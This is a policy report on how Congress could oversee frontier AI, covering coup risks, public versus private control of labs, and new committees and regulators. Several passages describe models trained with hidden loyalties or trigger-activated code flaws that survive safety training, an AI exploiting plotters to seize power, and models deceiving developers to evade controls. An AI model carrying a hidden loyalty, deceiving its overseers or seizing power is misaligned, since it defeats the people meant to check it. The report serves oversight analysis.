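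Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while working for one person. If AI systems then designed their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to later models, including ones that run weapons or government offices. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are most likely to plant such a loyalty, especially if they have already replaced most of their staff with AI.

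Finally, a few people could keep the best models for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could use the models to plan political strategy, design weapons, or break into military systems controlled by others. They might not need to control a whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when other forces did not intervene.

Each of these would weaken different checks that a legislature relies on.

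| Route to power | Legislative checks it would weaken | Main untested premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials and soldiers | Whistleblowers, testimony from staff, and funding cuts that work by stopping salaries | AI can run an office or a military unit without people who could refuse |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | Audits and agency reports, if compromised systems help to prepare them | The loyalty survives testing and passes to later models |
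| Only a few people can use the best AI | Outside experts and auditors, who would have nothing comparable to work with | One group can stay far enough ahead of everyone else |

Experiments provide some evidence that an AI model could have hidden loyalties. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe computer code unless a particular trigger appeared, in which case they inserted flaws. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, three of four teams found a hidden objective that colleagues had planted in a model. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Auditors working for Congress would probably need the same access as the successful teams. But these experiments tested simple behaviours in a laboratory, and it would be much harder to build a model that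 kept a secret loyalty through several generations while working in a real army.

Some groups already get exclusive access to AI models for short periods. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic thought its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. The president's June order also lets officials and chosen partners see some models early. A coup would require a much larger and longer lead, and its opponents would have to fail to use the AI they had.

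Replacing officials and soldiers with AI may take longest. To arrest a legislator, even a very capable model would need robots, drones or people who follow its instructions. Ministries and armies also tend to adopt new systems one office at a time, which would give Congress some warning if it knew what they were buying.

The argument also depends on the AI doing what the plotters want. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the work, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI systems with the takeover and could not easily have people monitor them. That makes a coup riskier for the plotters, though not necessarily for everyone else, and an overconfident leader might try anyway.

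A central programme would make some of this easier. A hidden loyalty, like an accidental flaw, could reach every agency that used the programme's models, and there would be no rival American lab to find it. Whoever ran the programme would also decide who could use its best work. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. But their concern about company leaders applies just as much to today's private labs.

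### The case against private control

The heads of a few companies already decide which frontier models to build, what those models will refuse to do, and who may use them. Voters cannot remove these executives. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the companies' records, and outside auditors generally see only what a contract or law entitles them to see. The First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches usually do not bind companies, so a citizen who could sue a public AI laboratory for political censorship would normally have no such claim against a private one.

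Companies can also abandon their original aims. An essay on Schneier on Security notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who feared what ordinary corporations would do with AI and who said their own labs could be trusted to act in humanity's interest. The essay argues that market incentives then turned both into giant corporations that protect investors' interests. Congress could write a public programme's duties into law so that its managers could not drop them. It could have GAO check compliance, and it could cut the programme's funding if officials ignored those duties.

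The Anthropic dispute supports this case, even though many people will agree with the two limits that Anthropic wanted. Those limits existed because one company insisted on them, and a different chief executive could have given them up for a contract. The Pentagon could reasonably say that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the country defends itself. A government with its own models would not depend on any supplier's terms. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) had argued two years earlier that national security was a reason to build such public capacity.

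The journalist Spencer Ackerman went much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column published on 30 October that called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be "left in the hands of oligarchs". He began with Anthropic's view of when regulators should block a model, which he described as permission for AI to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people at a time. This is unfair, because a threshold for government intervention does not permit anyone to cause harm below it. But he has a point that companies should not decide when the state may stop them. After readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies, Ackerman wrote a second article three days later, saying that he would never support a bailout and suggesting in the subtitle that the owners be given "$20 and bus fare".

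If the government seized an AI company, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation, so it could not lawfully acquire a valuable company for a token sum. The larger problem is that a seizure in 2026 would have given control to the administration that had excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ackerman's concern that AI companies are becoming part of the security state is a reason to worry about handing them to that state without strict conditions.

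### The case against public control

By June 2026 politicians on both the left and the right were considering public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and some senior Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought nationalisation unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026).

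Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejected all of these ideas on 8 June. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that both replace market competition with political decisions, since officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. In a market, obscure companies can overtake the leaders within a few years, as some of today's AI firms did. Under nationalisation, Thierer expects companies to compete for political favour, and licences and reviews to protect existing companies until the industry becomes a regulated monopoly. He would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

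There is evidence for the charge of favouritism. Officials announced Defense Production Act funding beside candidates of their own party, and a planned federal stake in USA Rare Earth depended on private money raised by a firm run by the commerce secretary's sons. Thierer is less convincing on competition. Training a frontier model now costs so much that few newcomers can try, and the market alone does not make the few companies that can afford it answer to the public. The Anthropic case does not fully fit either of his categories. The government used its power as a customer to punish a company for a decision about its own product, without buying shares or imposing a general rule.

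The balance of power depends less on ownership than on who exercises the owner's rights. The Intel deal mostly settles who exercises them by tying the government's votes to the company board's. If a law gave the government half of an AI company without saying who would vote the shares, a cabinet secretary would probably vote them on the president's instructions. The law could instead make the shares nonvoting or have an independent trustee hold them.

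### Executive order or statute?

Most of the abuses Thierer fears become easier when the executive acts alone. A president who created a central AI programme by order could change its purpose overnight, choose its leaders without Senate confirmation, and decide what Congress heard about it. A law could divide these powers and require reports.

| | Programme created by order | Programme created by a law that divides authority |
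|---|---|---|
| Who can change its purpose | The president, at any time | Congress, by passing another law |
| Who approves training runs and military uses | Whomever the president chooses | Separate officials with duties fixed by law |
| What Congress learns | What the administration shares or a committee extracts | Reports on fixed dates, including reports of refusals and incidents |
| What courts can enforce | The Constitution and existing laws | Those, and the programme's own limits |
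| Position under Jackson's categories | Often the zone of twilight | Strongest within the law's limits, weakest outside them |

A vaguely worded law on frontier AI could be more dangerous than a presidential order. Laws usually give a president power as well as limiting it. An order to take control of frontier AI would be open to serious challenge because Congress had not approved it. A law that told the president to secure American leadership in AI would remove much of the basis for that challenge. Presidents have used the words "national defense" in the Defense Production Act to support vaccines, clean energy and gas pipelines, and could interpret "AI leadership" just as broadly.

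Dividing authority within the executive branch is also hard. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal by the president. In 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of several boards while their lawsuits continued, although laws protected them from dismissal without cause. Congress could still have one agency build models and another approve them, but a determined president might dismiss the leaders of both.

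Atomic weapons offer a precedent. After 1946 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's orders. This gave civilians a real role for several years and restrained the generals, but it did not restrain the president. Truman transferred complete weapons to the air force in 1951, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

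Checks are stronger when a president cannot remove them by dismissing someone. Congress can make a programme's funding expire every year and give congressional auditors direct access to models and computer logs. It can also ban particular uses, as Slotkin's bill would. Such a ban would apply whichever company or public laboratory supplied the model, and a president who ignored it would be acting in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

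Courts would still be slow. Almost seven months passed between Hegseth's announcement and the D.C. Circuit's decision, long enough for developers to replace a model with a better one. Any law would therefore need some protections that work before a case reaches a judge. Davidson and colleagues suggest that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers train models to refuse to help with one.

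That last safeguard conflicts with the Anthropic ruling. The D.C. Circuit accepted a model's built-in refusals as evidence of a security risk, so a developer that builds in such refusals could lose its government business. If Congress wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, it will need to require those refusals by law and bar agencies from excluding suppliers because of them.

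## Which new committees or offices could improve oversight of frontier AI?

A joint committee with a legal right to information would probably be the strongest new overseer Congress could create, but it would be hard to set up. Smaller changes would help whichever committee does the work. Congress could hire more technical staff, clear more of them to see secret material, and require officials to tell it promptly about serious incidents. None of this would let Congress itself order a company to stop training a model, so it would have to pass a law giving that power to an office in the executive branch.

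Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly after winning the midterm elections, and that the debate had become part of their leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader, promised a joint committee. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates to consider a Senate-only select committee.

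Schumer was reelected Democratic leader by secret ballot on 1 December (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Van Hollen received 12 votes (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). The ballot left open the question of new committees. But Schumer's spokesperson had already said that Schumer was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs of existing committees, so those committees start with an advantage over any new one.

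### Four tests for an overseer

An overseer of frontier AI needs access to secret information, because the government classifies its hacking tests and companies keep most of their own results private. It needs enough technical skill to tell whether an official's answer makes sense. It also needs some power over money or law, or officials can ignore it. It should be independent of the programme it watches. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lacked this independence because its members had helped to build the atomic programme.

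| Option | Secret information | Technical skill | Power over money or law | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Good, with subpoenas and cleared staff | Depends on hiring, and may not last | Weak if it can only recommend bills | Good at first |
| Joint committee | Best, if a law obliges officials to inform it | Depends on hiring, but staff could stay for years | Strong only if it can write bills | Likely to weaken with time |
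| Existing committees | Divided among them | Uneven | Strongest | Mixed, since members often defend the agencies they fund |
| Executive safety board or office | Good, including access to models | Potentially the best | Could enforce rules on companies | Weak towards the president |
| Revived Office of Technology Assessment | Limited without clearances | Strong | None | Strong towards the executive |
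| Larger GAO technical team | Good, except for some intelligence work | Strong | None | Strong towards the executive |
| More cleared staff | Better for every committee | Helps only if they are experts | None | The executive grants the clearances |
| Incident notices to Congress | Good, but only about incidents | None | None | Depends on officials' honesty |

### A Senate select committee

On 29 September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona gave more detail in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, asking for a committee with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power, starting with the new Congress. The committee would hold hearings on national security and on AI's effects on workers,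 children and elections, then recommend legislation.

The Senate could create this committee by passing a resolution, without the agreement of the House or the president. But senators can debate such a resolution at length, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Democrats expected to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need some Republican support.

A select committee would be well suited to overseeing the Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders run agencies that report to different committees. It could question all four together, so none could say another agency had made the decision.

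Under Gallego's plan, the committee would be weak on legislation because it would send its recommendations to the Commerce Committee or another existing committee, which could ignore them. The House used this model from 2019 to 2022 for a select committee on modernising Congress, which had equal numbers of members from each party. It made about 200 recommendations, and other bodies carried out many of them. But those were mostly about matters such as staff pay and scheduling, which divide the parties much less than rules for AI companies do.

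The Senate could give an AI committee more power than this. Its Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can write bills and has become permanent. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Hickenlooper asked for a committee with "power and resources" but also said it could "complement" existing committees. He did not say whether it should write bills.

In the same letter, Hickenlooper wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which gives Republicans a reason to be wary. Such an argument is ordinary in a leadership race among Democrats, but it conflicts with Luján's and Gallego's hopes for a bipartisan body. If Republicans see the committee as a campaign platform, officials could dismiss its requests as partisan, and its findings would be less likely to lead to a law.

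### A joint committee

In a reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee to develop legislation and hear from a range of experts, since AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). He also wanted to strengthen the existing committees. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who backed him for leader, wants a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

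A joint committee would put Congress's knowledge of a secret programme in one place. The House and Senate could share one expert staff instead of competing for the same few people, and officials would need to give only one full account of their work.

The two chambers could create the committee themselves, but they would need a law to require agencies to keep it "fully and currently informed", as the Atomic Energy Commission was required to do for its oversight committee. Members could put this requirement in the annual defence bill, which President Trump would be reluctant to veto. Even then, the committee could not block an agency's decision by itself, because the Supreme Court ruled out such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*.

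Giving the committee power to write bills would be even harder, because chairs in both chambers would have to give up some authority. Senators care a great deal about these positions. MPR News reported that some withheld public support from Schumer while they negotiated over committee assignments or leadership posts.

The Joint Committee on Taxation, created in 1926, is a less ambitious model. The House and Senate tax committees still write the bills. The joint committee's main asset is its non-partisan staff of economists and lawyers, who estimate what the bills would cost, and the law lets its chief of staff obtain confidential tax returns. An AI version could employ engineers with a similar right to see test results and incident reports. It would pass the first two tests without taking the power to write bills from existing committees, which might make it easier to create than a committee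 modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Any permanent joint committee could grow too close to the programme it oversees. Congress could limit how long members serve, but would then lose expertise. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit on Intelligence Committee service in 2004 so that experienced members could stay. It would be better to require the joint committee to share what it learns with other committees that have cleared staff, so that it doesn't monopolize information as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

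### The existing committees

Existing committees already have the power that new committees would have to request. The House science committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June 2026, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Representative Lofgren's office. That month the committee also considered a bill on a federal AI centre. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Secretary would have to appoint the centre's director within three months, and the responsible committee in each chamber would receive a study.

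Zoe Lofgren is in line to chair the science committee from January. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), she named AI, quantum technology and fusion as three priorities for legislation. She also wanted laws that were "more prescriptive on how money is spent", because agencies had held back money that Congress told them to spend. Such laws could help with AI programmes whose budgets depend on what officials choose to count.

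But Lofgren also plans to investigate withheld research funds, cancelled energy grants and the closure of the Environmental Protection Agency's research office. Her staff would have to divide their time between AI and many other subjects, which the staff of a committee that dealt only with AI would not have to do.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles in October in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that her plan included a role for federal testing. If she becomes chair, she can turn those principles into a bill without waiting for the Senate to create a new committee or office.

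The record of existing committees is still discouraging. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, a bipartisan group that included Schumer, published a plan for AI legislation that left most of the work to those committees. The group also encouraged the executive to update Congress on its AI activities "in a timely fashion", but this did not oblige the executive to do so. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September 2026.

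A new committee probably would not have saved those talks, because some of the disagreement is about policy. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2026, thinks a federal AI law must deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let states go further than the federal rules. Members of a select committee would have to settle the same question.

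A new committee would also add to the number that agencies answer to, unless existing committees gave up some jurisdiction. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. With that many, officials can spend a lot of time preparing testimony while no committee follows a problem to the end.

Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, a first step that costs almost nothing. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to issue subpoenas or write bills. The main obstacle so far has been finding votes for a bill in both parties, and a caucus can still help with that.

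### Executive offices that could give orders

Congress cannot enforce safety rules itself or give that job to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of GAO could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. Several bills would therefore place a regulator in the Commerce Department. The important questions are who appoints its leaders, who sees its reports and what it can order.

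On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed an AI Safety Board that would set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Companies would have to give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) described in July made pre-release testing compulsory but left incident reporting voluntary.

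Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, which any one senator can prevent, and Cruz objected. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that Congress should not legislate on AI hastily, and that he was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

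Cruz's concern about authority is serious. A president who controlled the board could use it to delay a company he disliked, much as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over its terms. Judges would check the board from outside the executive, but the Anthropic case also showed how slow they can be. Congress could let the board order a short halt and require a court to review the order within days. This would protect the company from abuse and let the board stop a dangerous release without waiting for a full trial.

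Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed another regulator in her FRONTIER Act. The original version would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. It attributed the difference to a change of title, since an earlier draft had given the job to the director of the federal testing centre. The revised bill would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head.

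The idea has had Republican support before. In 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties proposed an AI safety review office led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary (FedScoop, 2024).

Confirmation lets senators question the nominee, but a president can fill a vacant post for months with an acting official and can dismiss a confirmed one. The House has no vote on nominees, so it would have to rely on the office's budget and on reports required by law. The Commerce Department also has its own interests in the industry, since it promotes American exports and negotiated the government's stake in Intel. Putting the regulator there would risk repeating the conflict of interest that helped lead to the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission.

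The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, also relies on federal supervision of frontier developers. As with the other two, Congress could not judge the supervisor's independence until the text specified who appoints it, whether committees receive its reports, and whether it can stop a release.

Independent auditors could reduce reliance on a single regulator, but only if they did not depend on the companies. The letter from ARI and its allies asked for mandatory, independent audits. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act would have required GAO to report annually on whether auditors remained independent of AI companies. Congress would then have learned from its own staff if auditors had lost their independence, rather than from the regulator that relied on them.

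### Technical staff

Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress could do just by funding it again. Its last annual budget was roughly $50 million in 2026 prices, which is tiny compared with the budgets of the programmes it would study.

If a new office worked as slowly as the old one, it would probably finish examining a model only after developers had replaced it, so it would also need to produce short papers in weeks. Longer studies would still be useful for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether a secure government laboratory could prevent the theft of models.

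Congress could expand the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sooner than it could set up a new office. GAO already has a technology team, a legal right to see most agency records and experience with AI contracts. Its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, so a president has little influence over its findings. Congress is a bigger threat to its budget. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, although the cut did not become law.

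If Congress funds only one of these, the GAO team is the better choice, because auditors with access to records could start work on existing programmes immediately. A separate office would be more useful for technologies that Congress has not yet funded.

Both will find it hard to recruit. Public bodies cannot match what AI companies pay, and many of the people they hire will have worked for those companies or hope to do so later. Congress could hire university researchers on short secondments and require all technical staff to disclose their shares in AI companies. It could also bar staff from working on matters that involve a recent employer, but strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

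### Clearances and incident notices

Technical experts would be of limited use in overseeing classified tests if they could not read the results. Both chambers restrict how many aides can hold high-level clearances, and executive agencies carry out the background checks, which often take months. An engineer whom a committee hires in January 2027 might therefore be unable to read any secret parts of the Super Intelligence Force's report when it is due in February.

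Congressional leaders could arrange security clearances for a small group of specialists who would serve several committees. Every additional clearance slightly raises the risk of a leak, but that risk seems worth taking for a few engineers, because members would otherwise hear about a technical subject only from the officials they are supposed to check.

Congress also needs to hear about serious AI incidents quickly. Requiring companies to report them to a regulator achieves this only if the regulator must pass the reports on to Congress. A 2014 law on federal computer security requires agencies to notify Congress of a major breach of their own systems within seven days. Congress could set a similar deadline for officials who receive AI incident reports, including those who run the Super Intelligence Force's warning system.

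Committees need notice of serious incidents before they become disasters, but notices of every minor fault would be useless. The original FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable definition of what to report. According to *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Trahan's office, critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of these four triggers require no harm. Committees would therefore hear about near misses while there was still time to act.

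Sending each notice to the responsible committees, with a classified annex where necessary, would let their staff read it and ask for the records behind it. If the notices went only to party leaders, as the briefings on the atomic bomb did, the recipients would have little time or expertise to judge them.

### The risk of capture

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts any of this will work. He argues that technology executives help write the rules for their own industry and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Massie would rather rely on a president and cabinet willing to resist the industry, but companies can also lobby and fund presidents.

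His argument bears on the choice between one AI committee and several. A single powerful committee would give companies one obvious target for their lobbying and donations, and members whose states have large data centres would want to join it. Dividing the work among several committees makes them harder to capture, but it also makes it easier for an official to avoid giving any of them a complete answer. A joint expert staff serving all of them would be a reasonable compromise, because no single committee would control what the others could learn.
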